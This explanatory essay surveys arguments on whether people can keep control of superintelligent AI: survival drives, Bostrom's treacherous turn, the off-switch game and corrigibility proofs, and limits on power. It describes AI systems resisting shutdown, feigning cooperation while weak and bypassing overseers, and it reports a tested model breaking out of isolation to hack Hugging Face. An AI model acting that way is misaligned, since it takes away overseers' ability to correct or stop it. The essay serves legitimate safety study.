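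Sceptics often object that survival drives come from evolution, not intelligence. People fear death because their ancestors avoided it. Nobody bred computers that way, so a very intelligent computer might not care whether it keeps running. Bostrom accepts much of this, writing that an artificial mind need not care about survival, food or reputation for their own sake. But he argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself.

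Bostrom's reply does not hold for every goal, though it is sometimes stated as if it did. Ordinary chess programs beat every human player and do nothing to stop anyone from closing them, because they choose only among chess moves and their calculations do not include the possibility of being closed. For the reply to apply, a system must have a goal that concerns the outside world, and it must be able to foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it. It must also put that goal above everything else, including the instruction to stop. Critics object to this last assumption in particular. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, criticizes Omohundro for treating AI systems as goal-seekers for which the end always justifies the means.

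Omohundro does offer an argument for the assumption. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending money on petrol without ending up better off by their own standards. The expected utility theorem in economics implies, roughly, that an agent can avoid being exploited like this only if it acts as though it were maximising the average value of some score over the possible outcomes. Omohundro infers that a self-improving system would remove its own inconsistencies until it behaved that way.

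This inference has two weaknesses. Bostrom points out that an agent which doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and that removing them takes effort. More seriously, consistency doesn't determine what an agent values. An agent could consistently give its highest score to stopping when its operators tell it to. The theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, though designers might find it difficult to build.

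The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis without assuming a particular goal, by supposing that the agent's desires are random. In a simple case, staying on leaves nine outcomes possible, while being switched off leads to a tenth. If the agent's liking for each outcome is random and independent of the others, its favourite will be one of the first nine 90% of the time, so it will usually prefer to stay on. But engineers do not choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept being switched off. The calculation shows a tendency that training would have to overcome, but not whether training can do so.

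The second premise is therefore plausible for strongly goal-directed agents with long-term goals, and weak for other systems. Companies have a commercial reason to build such agents, since customers want them to finish long tasks without supervision. There is also some recent evidence that such systems get around barriers. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The hack fits Omohundro's prediction that intelligent systems would treat barriers as problems to solve, but it isn't evidence that the model was trying to avoid being switched off.

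### Good behaviour while weak

An obvious objection to the first two premises is that people would notice a badly behaved system and fix it while it was still weak. Bostrom answers with the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and then pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher (2014) treats this idea as an important part of Bostrom's case for doom.

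The chess robot shows how one unchanging goal could produce both cooperation and rebellion. Suppose it will win 100 more games if it cooperates and people keep it running under supervision, 1,000 if it rebels successfully, and none if it rebels and fails. Rebellion is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 10%, so the robot cooperates at 2% and rebels at 30%. An observer who had seen only the weak robot would have no reason to expect it to rebel later. *Treacherous Turn*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly explains that an agent cooperates early on because it gains from trade while it cannot yet take what it wants by force.

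Some treacherous turns would involve no deception beforehand. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be helpful, pleasant and profitable. Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it has no hidden plan to discover. Bostrom also imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way. Its engineers shut it down, think they have learned something, and put more trust in a successor with much the same goal.

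Bostrom argues more broadly that people could draw the wrong lesson from experience. As driverless cars and military robots improve, they have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer, which could be true for weak systems but false for strong ones.

This premise makes good behaviour almost useless as evidence. If bad behaviour shows that a system is dangerous and good behaviour shows only that it may be waiting, no ordinary record of use could be reassuring. The AI company Mechanize calls such arguments unfalsifiable in an essay that *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces with comments. The company complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments and parables where readers would expect evidence. Mechanize has an interest in the matter, since it acknowledges that critics say its own work will destroy the world, but its complaint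 is reasonable. The premise describes something that could happen, and people need other evidence to judge how likely it is. Researchers could, for example, lead a weak system to believe that it had a chance to escape and see what it did, though the results might not apply to much stronger systems.

### The failure that nobody can repair

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler explains the fourth premise by comparing superintelligence to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere. The Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than $100 million, seems to have crashed because its engineers had not anticipated the conditions perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would be even harder.

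The comparison is helpful, but the AI case differs in important ways. After a crash, engineers can build another lander, but as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and put better safeguards in place afterwards. A misaligned superintelligence might also work against its engineers, which a lander doesn't do. On the other hand, AI developers, unlike Mars engineers, can use each system in real conditions for months or years before they build a more capable one.

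How much that experience helps depends on how AI systems become able to resist correction. If one system gains that ability suddenly, nobody may be able to stop it. If many systems develop it slowly, some failures will happen while people can still fix them and learn from them. The fourth premise is close to a truism once a single system is beyond everyone's control. The dispute is over whether that would happen suddenly, which depends partly on how fast AI improves itself.

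### How strong is the conclusion?

Several reviewers think Yudkowsky and Soares claim more than they prove. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds their book more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises they do not fully explain. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what they say and thinks they deal fairly well with many common reasons for not worrying. But she also thinks they prove much less than they state, and that their case rests on three stated premises and two unstated ones. The strong wording is deliberate, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one.

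The title makes a demanding claim. Suppose each of the four premises above has the same chance of being true, given the ones before it. For all four to be true with a probability of 10%, each needs a chance of about 56%. For 95%, each needs almost 99%. The arguments for the premises mostly show that something could happen or tends to happen, so they fit an overall probability of 10% much better than one of 95%. A 10% chance of losing control permanently would still be very serious.

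This calculation could also understate the risk, because people might lose control in other ways. Amadori and colleagues include the possibility that people gradually hand over control as AI systems replace them in the economy, politics and social life, which would not require any system to hide its goals or seize power. So someone who rejects the second or third premise still has to explain why people would not give up control voluntarily.

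### Statements from inside the laboratories

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to CBS News. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

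Hubinger agreed with him publicly and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and that the company was not clearly heading towards a solution. According to Singh, Hubinger said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than the company had expected. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he considered the risk from existing models low.

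Hubinger's remark about the plan is better evidence than his probability. He leads alignment science at one of the main companies, so he would very likely know if it had a plan. His figure of a little over 10% is a personal estimate, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. It is also an estimate of extinction, not of loss of control, which people could survive. It is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, and it means he thinks humanity will probably survive the decade.

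Pachocki's statement was similar but more cautious. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Employees of AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but that hardly explains why they would say their employers cannot yet make those products safe, or ask for slower development. In July more than 1,300 of them had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Like Good in 1998, they worried about competition as well as the machines, but they still thought governments could do something about it.

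## The view that control can be designed in or kept

The chess robot of the previous section tries to stop people from unplugging it because it is certain of its goal and can't win games while it is off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues propose building machines that try to do what people want but are unsure what that is. Such a machine would treat an attempt to unplug it as evidence that it had got something wrong. Some people who expect control to last would instead limit what the machine has the power to do, and others expect engineers to solve the problem while developing the technology, as they have solved many others.

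### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, reduces the proposal to a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly how good the action would be for her, because she can't write down everything she wants. But she can judge the action once the robot has proposed it.

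Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options then have these average values:

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who knows which case is the true one yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, since she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Deferring is best because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains a little by deferring, because the human will stop it in the 1% of cases where the action is bad.

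The proof requires the human's choice to depend on how good the action is. If the off switch were pressed at random, waiting would yield only an average of acting and switching off, which can't be better than the better of the two. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had tried to alter a given goal so that a robot would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. Their best result was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The uncertain robot is an improvement because it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

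The robot in the game is rational and pursues a goal, yet it prefers to leave its off switch working. This answers part of the case for losing control, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would have the same reason to avoid shutdown.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 6 − 14*e* instead of 6. The robot still defers if *e* is below about 43%, and otherwise switches itself off.

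A more confident robot defers less readily. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting yields 8.5 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it defers only if *e* is below about 0.095. The same calculation gives the limit for other levels of confidence:

| Confidence that the action is good | Best value without the human | Value of deferring | The robot defers if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
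| 60% | 0 (switch off) | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 80% | 4 (act) | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 (act) | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 (act) | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

When the robot is 95% confident that its action is good, 9.5*e* of the 10.5*e* it loses by deferring comes from the human stopping good actions by mistake. The robot bypasses her mainly to avoid those mistakes.

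Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, E[π′] is how steeply that probability rises, on average, as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is more inclined to defer if it is very uncertain or if the human is good at telling better actions from worse ones. It is less inclined to defer if it already has a strong opinion and expects her to overrule it. Sometimes it is right not to defer. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

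Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a simplification close to the example above, with one probability for the robot's belief and another for the human's rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

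### Does deference fade?

The main objection is that uncertainty tends to disappear as a machine learns. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it gains no new information from their orders. A human who errs 5% of the time can still stop a robot that is 95% sure, but not one that is 99% sure. A superintelligence might learn what people want very quickly, while people keep making mistakes at about the same rate. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, after an entry on the website Arbital cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024).

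One could reply that people should want the robot's deference to fade. If the robot's 99% confidence is accurate and the human errs 5% of the time, acting yields 9.7 on average and deferring about 9.4, so the human is better off on average if the robot ignores her. This is correct about her welfare, but she loses control of the robot. It is then like Yampolskiy's self-driving car under delegated control, which may keep driving when the passenger tells it to stop.

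The reply also assumes that the robot's confidence is accurate. Suppose the robot is 99% sure, but actions like this one are good only 60% of the time. It will act and lose 2 on average, whereas deferring to the same human would have gained 5.3. It will also dismiss her attempt to stop it as one of her mistakes. The off-switch game therefore gives people no control when the robot is this overconfident, which is when they need it most.

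Designers could keep the machine uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies makes worse choices, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers could instead try to reduce human error by giving people more time, better information or AI assistants. At 99.9% confidence, however, the human may make no more than one mistake in 500, which is a hard standard to meet when judging plans that she barely understands.

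Two further problems don't depend on the machine becoming confident. One is that the human in the game is the robot's only source of information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. If the robot could learn the truth another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. In the first example, this would yield the full 6, compared with 6 − 14*e* for deferring.

The other problem arises when the machine knows something that the human doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports Garber and colleagues' finding that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. In the first example, suppose the robot has seen that the action is worth +10 but can't explain this to the human. She knows only the odds, which give an average of −2, so she will switch the robot off if it defers to her. Deferring therefore yields 0 and acting yields 10, so a robot that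 wants only what is best for her will bypass her. A superintelligence would often know things that it couldn't explain to people, so this case might be typical.

### Deference without doubt

These problems have led some researchers to look for ways to make agents corrigible without relying on uncertainty. Corrigible agents let their operators correct them or shut them down even when this conflicts with the agents' current goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that a small set of values guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the game of Garber and colleagues. The values are ranked lexicographically, which means that a lower-ranked value matters only when the options are tied on every higher-ranked one. If keeping the off switch working ranks above the task, no amount of success at the task can compensate for disabling the switch.

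Such a robot would defer to the human in every row of the table, whatever her error rate, so it would also accept her mistakes. At 99% confidence and with 5% errors, this means a loss of about 0.3 per decision, which seems small in exchange for a lasting ability to stop the machine.

The proof covers a robot that has these values, and giving them to a real system is harder. Nayebi counts the switch as functional if the robot is off after it waits and the human chooses to switch it off. A human whom the robot had misled might never press the switch, so it is of little use unless the robot is also honest. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers can't directly write values into a trained system. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, considers neural networks inherently uncontrollable, apart from statistical guarantees, because nobody can understand or modify their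 individual parts. That goes too far, since an operator can switch off a network without understanding it, but it explains why a proof about an ideal agent may be hard to apply to a trained one.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more optimistic about training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state the system tends to return to after small disturbances. *The Veto Variable* accepts this as plausible but notes that it depends on whether the trained behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. Any system that could disable its own off switch unnoticed would be in such a situation, which developers can only imitate in tests.

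Russell's proposal and its successors make it credible that a controllable superintelligence could exist, but they don't yet give developers a way to build one.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Power doesn't follow from intelligence alone. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors did before technology, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge.

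Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems are likely to keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But they argue that for people to lose control, a capable system must also gain a lot of power and then use it against them. Many researchers who work on superintelligence assume that the system will gain this power and try to ensure that it has good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep it from gaining the power.

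Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from ordinary engineering and computer security to having a person approve every decision, because that person would soon approve everything without checking, or a less careful competitor would win the business. For an AI system that pays a company's bills, "least privilege" would mean giving it access to only one account. A circuit breaker would stop all payments above a daily total, auditors would check samples, and the bank would hold large transfers for a day so that staff could reverse them. None of these measures requires anyone to know what the system is pursuing, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that control without alignment doesn't seem "particularly hard". They add that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design,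 just as the bill-paying system would still lack the password to a second account after making itself more intelligent.

They also expect organisations to give AI systems power slowly. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) reports a related objection from Richard Loosemore, who called the doomsday scenarios logically incoherent.

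This is a good answer to the worry that a machine will misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker answer to the worry that it will understand them perfectly and pursue something else. In the same article, Soares argues that an AI must prefer moral behaviour as well as understand it. A system that only understood it could pass every early test, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They note that testers can examine a system's internals, and that advances in AI help to detect deception as well as to produce it.

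"AI as Normal Technology" classifies catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show its true probability to be zero. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The classification is reasonable, but it doesn't justify complacency, since astronomers resolved the question about YR4 by taking the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring.

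### Can intelligence be turned into power?

Limits on power consist of software, hardware and people, and a superintelligence would be very good at hacking and persuasion, so it might obtain the second password without anyone giving it access. This is the most serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They try to answer it by denying that AI will be much more capable than people assisted by AI.

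Chess seems to be a counterexample to their view, since a human can hardly improve on a computer's moves. They reply that chess rewards speed of calculation, which matters in few real tasks, and that even in a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools can handle the fast parts while people control the whole. They make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasters are already near the limit because chance makes much of politics unpredictable for everyone.

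Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which superintelligence arrives very soon, answered that evolution had no reason to make humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were comparing AI with people using tools, not with unaided brains. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because people enforce the limits on an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly complain that some experiments test only whether people can be persuaded to change their minds or give up a £20 bonus, which tells us little about whether a guard would open a door he knows he must keep shut.

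Hacking tests this view more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but OpenAI was only testing the model that broke out of its isolated environment and into Hugging Face. They could fairly answer that isolation was just one layer of defence, that engineers can strengthen it, and that the attack did not lead to a lasting loss of control. But future defences will have to withstand more capable systems. The password example assumes that the system can't take the password, which will become less certain as systems get better at hacking.

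People could also give the power away. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting risks to discourage it. Self-driving cars support this expectation. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo and fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But with social media, which they also discuss, market forces did too little to prevent harm and regulators acted slowly. They explain the difference partly by the fact that the cause of a crash is easier to trace than the cause of damage to society. If people handed control to AI systems through thousands of convenient decisions, the harm would also be harder to trace than a crash, as it was with social media. Their essay also excludes military AI, where an enemy's speed could be a strong reason to take people out of the decision.

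*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack reply by oliviahelens, makes a more general objection. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects are gradual, and then infer from this continuity that AI is normal. This is a weak basis for concluding that control will last, because a technology can spread slowly for decades and still become impossible to withdraw.

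Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", describe a world with advanced AI but no superintelligence, and say they don't know what comes after that world. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic thinks might increase the risk of losing control. Their case is therefore stronger for the systems of the next few years than for the kind of system this dispute is about.

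Their recommendations have moved closer to those of their opponents. In November 2025 Kapoor and others published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), with the opponents who wrote *AI 2027*. An abstract of the statement says that alignment remains unsolved and that safety therefore can't rest on training alone. It recommends keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. Even people who doubt that such limits will be enough can find them useful.

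Someone still has to put the limits in place. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a writer who thinks AI's emergent abilities justify restrictions on what companies may release. They prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, but they discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in it and concede that "getting our policy act together is hard". Even if control is technically easy, that won't be enough to keep people in control if governments don't act.

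### LeCun's combination

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and its parent company Meta for many years, combines the two approaches. He has long argued that machines will not want to dominate people unless somebody gives them that drive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with him for the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself.

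LeCun would design AI systems to act only by pursuing objectives that engineers build in, including fixed ones that serve as guardrails. He expects such systems to develop gradually, as aircraft engines did, with engineers fixing faults as they go. If somebody builds a dangerous system anyway, he expects others to use their own AI systems against it.

In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from a human about what to pursue, so it will bypass any human who might err unless the objective tells it to defer. Built-in objectives such as LeCun's guardrails would therefore have to include something like Nayebi's ordering of values, and engineers would have to state it correctly. Engineers could at least inspect these guardrails, which they can't do with goals that emerge from training. Countermeasures require a defending system about as capable as the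 attacker, so people would already need to have solved the control problem for the defender.

A sceptical essay in the magazine Persuasion offers an argument for gradual development: self-improvement can't accelerate forever, because virtually all processes reach an equilibrium. That is probably true, but it doesn't show where the equilibrium lies. Chess programs may also be approaching a limit, and they passed the best human players long ago. The argument supports continued human control only if self-improvement levels off near the human level.

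### Agar's batteries

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a more modest claim. He grants that nobody can yet solve the control problem but thinks it rational to expect a solution. He contrasts two other unsolved problems to show when such an expectation is reasonable. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Battery designers did not know exactly how to reach 600, but they knew roughly where to look and had only to continue what they were doing, so it was sensible to plan charging stations for the better battery. Nobody knows how to bring back a live *Tyrannosaurus* either, and no existing trend in technology leads there, so it would be odd to start building cages for one.

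Agar thinks the same progress in AI that creates the control problem will also solve it. He says Bostrom's thought experiments show at most that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had already decided to exterminate them, not that progress in AI is likely to produce one.

Agar's main reason is that agency, the ability to make plans about the world and carry them out, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines with real agency to be clumsy. If a cleaning robot started to ram people, its makers would notice and correct it. A clumsy but malevolent system might cut off the oxygen to its operator's room, but to start a nuclear war it would have to outwit everyone who guards the weapons. Agar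 therefore expects people to have many chances to correct AI systems as the systems grow more capable, much as parents correct children. He also expects the systems to keep one another in check.

Electric cars have since passed 600 kilometres, so Agar was right about batteries. But battery designers had advantages that AI developers may not have. They could measure their progress in kilometres, and a battery that fell short ran out. They also sold range, so customers paid them directly for solving the problem. There is no such measure of how controllable a superintelligence will be, and a system that passes every test may be safe or may just be good at passing tests. Customers do pay for AI systems that follow instructions, but mostly for the tasks they can already see. Agar cites a long-running trend for computing power and none for control, so his argument depends on the early machines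 being clumsy and on people noticing what they do.

### What has happened since 2016

AI systems have gained agency gradually, as Agar predicted. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and these agents still make obvious mistakes that developers can study. Hubinger's favourable view of most current language models also suggests that correction works to some extent.

But the agents have not been equally clumsy at everything. Agar bases part of his case on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks people find hard, such as chess, are easy for machines, while many tasks people find easy, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, are hard for them. Hacking is much more like chess than like making coffee, so a machine may become good at getting out of a computer while it is still bad at physical tasks. The Hugging Face attack suggests that this is roughly what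 is happening. The paradox gives less protection than Agar thought, because a system can do a great deal of harm without acting physically.

Events have only partly supported his expectation that people would notice early misbehaviour. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and two earlier incidents that came to light only after it. The first, in May, involved RubyGems, a public library of software, and the second, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal. Noticing a fault helps little if the people who could learn from it hear about it months later. LawAI warns that such incidents may go unreported even under European law, which requires developers to report serious ones.

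Correcting an AI has also turned out to be less direct than Agar imagined. A trained network has no line of code that contains its goal, so programmers cannot rewrite "any offending lines of code", as he wrote they could. Developers can retrain the network and test whether its behaviour has changed, which puts them closer to the position of a parent than Agar hoped. AI systems also don't necessarily check one another as people do, because many agents are copies of the same model and are likely to share its flaws.

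Agar used his argument to oppose any delay in AI research, saying that slower progress would also postpone the solution. He compared the risk to that of a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack but is worth it for the exercise. Unlike jogging, however, AI research could put other people's lives at risk.

A better comparison is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. As Nautilus recounts, some biochemists in the 1970s thought it could cause a catastrophe and wanted it banned. Researchers went ahead, but they required airlocks for the riskiest experiments and weakened the microbes so that they would die outside the laboratory. Forty years later the catastrophe had not happened, despite lapses such as the forgotten smallpox vials found at a US government laboratory in 2014. This supports Agar's view that people can learn to control a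 technology they fear, although an AI might look for ways around its controls, which microbes don't do.

The Asilomar conference of 1975 doesn't support Agar's opposition to delay, because the biologist Paul Berg had called for a worldwide moratorium before the conference agreed on the rules. In July 2026, the signatories of an open letter asked for the option of a similar pause. They warned of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, according to the text Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces in his newsletter. They include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose work Agar was counting on for the solution. Delay would postpone that solution only where the research needs more capable systems than already exist. Developers could use a pause to improve their defences, their incident reports and their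 understanding of current models before the next system arrived.

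## The view that nobody can know in advance

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks confident optimists and pessimists both claim to know too much. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says of creating beings more intelligent than people, "We've never been in that situation before." He calls it crazy to say either that everything will be fine or that the machines will inevitably take over. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he named LeCun and Yudkowsky as the two extremes. Asked which he would bet on, he answered, "I simply don't know."

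There is a weak version of this view that almost everyone accepts. In 2023 Hinton said he couldn't see a path that "guarantees safety", according to Fortune (2024). The version worth disputing is that nobody has good enough evidence even to call lasting control likely or unlikely. People support it with three arguments, which they often run together:

- A person can't foresee what a more intelligent agent will do.
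- No self-improving superintelligence has ever existed, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability.
- Whether control lasts depends on future discoveries, and nobody can know a discovery before making it.

Each can be true without the others. A beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, but millions of past games show who usually wins. When surgeons first transplanted a heart from one person to another, in 1967, they had no earlier cases to go by, but they weren't dealing with anything smarter than themselves. Nobody in 1900 could have written down the physics of 1930, although the physicists of 1930 were no more intelligent and science already had a long record of discoveries.

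### Vinge's opaque wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came to the argument about prediction after the editor John Campbell rejected his attempt to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Campbell told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces Vinge's recollection. An author can call a character a genius but still has to think of the character's ideas.

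In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argued that this difficulty applies to history as well as fiction. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a point "where our models must be discarded", and wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He had "only analogies to point to" for what might happen a month or two afterwards. He thought a human-like mind running at very high speed would be a milder form of superhuman intelligence. He argued that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would probably not reach a single human insight in a thousand years of thinking, and he expected the strongest superhuman minds to differ from ours about as deeply as ours differ from a dog's.

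Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So a weaker player can't predict them all. This argument is close to a proof, but it covers only the smarter agent's exact actions, and much of what people want to know about a superintelligence is less specific.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the point with Vinge on an email list for technological optimists. Hal Finney discussed the popular comparison that superhuman minds are to people as people are to insects. He pointed out that insects predict some human behaviour, at the level of detail that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and cockroaches and lice thrive in human company. Similarly, people might predict some simple things about a superintelligence without understanding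 its thoughts.

In the debate, Vinge claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than it had been. He also ranked several scenarios by likelihood. A very sudden takeoff came first, and second was no singularity at all because people never learn to manage complex software. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the idea now seemed to mean little more than big changes once superhumans arrive. That seems fair, since Vinge couldn't have ranked the scenarios if the future were completely unpredictable. But Finney's comparison with insects offers little comfort to anyone who hopes for control, because a cockroach can predict people well enough to survive in a kitchen but can't direct, correct or stop them.

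### What a weaker chess player can know

Yudkowsky drew a more precise lesson from Vinge's argument. Vingean uncertainty is the state of being unable to predict the particular actions of a smarter agent while still being able to predict something about the outcome. The Elo rating system in chess puts numbers on it. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

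1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,300 | 0.06% |

A chess player rated 1500 who faces one rated 2800, as in the bottom row of the table, can expect to score about one point in 1,800 games. Even if he had a 50% chance of guessing each of his opponent's moves, which is generous, his chance of predicting 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion. Yet he can be more than 99.8% sure that he will lose. A wider rating gap makes the result easier to predict, even though it makes the moves harder to predict.

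Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but very different expectations about who will win. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas Deep Blue probably chose an unlikely move for a strength that the observer had missed.

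People who can't predict a smarter agent's actions can still predict some things. In chess, the weaker player can't predict the stronger player's moves but can be nearly certain of losing.

### Where the chess analogy stops

The weaker player's confidence depends on facts about chess that have no clear equivalent for a superintelligence. One is the opponent's 2800 rating, which comes from earlier games. The formula uses past results to make a forecast, and nobody has a record of contests between humans and a superintelligence. Even in chess, players 1,300 points apart seldom meet, so the 0.06% figure is an extrapolation.

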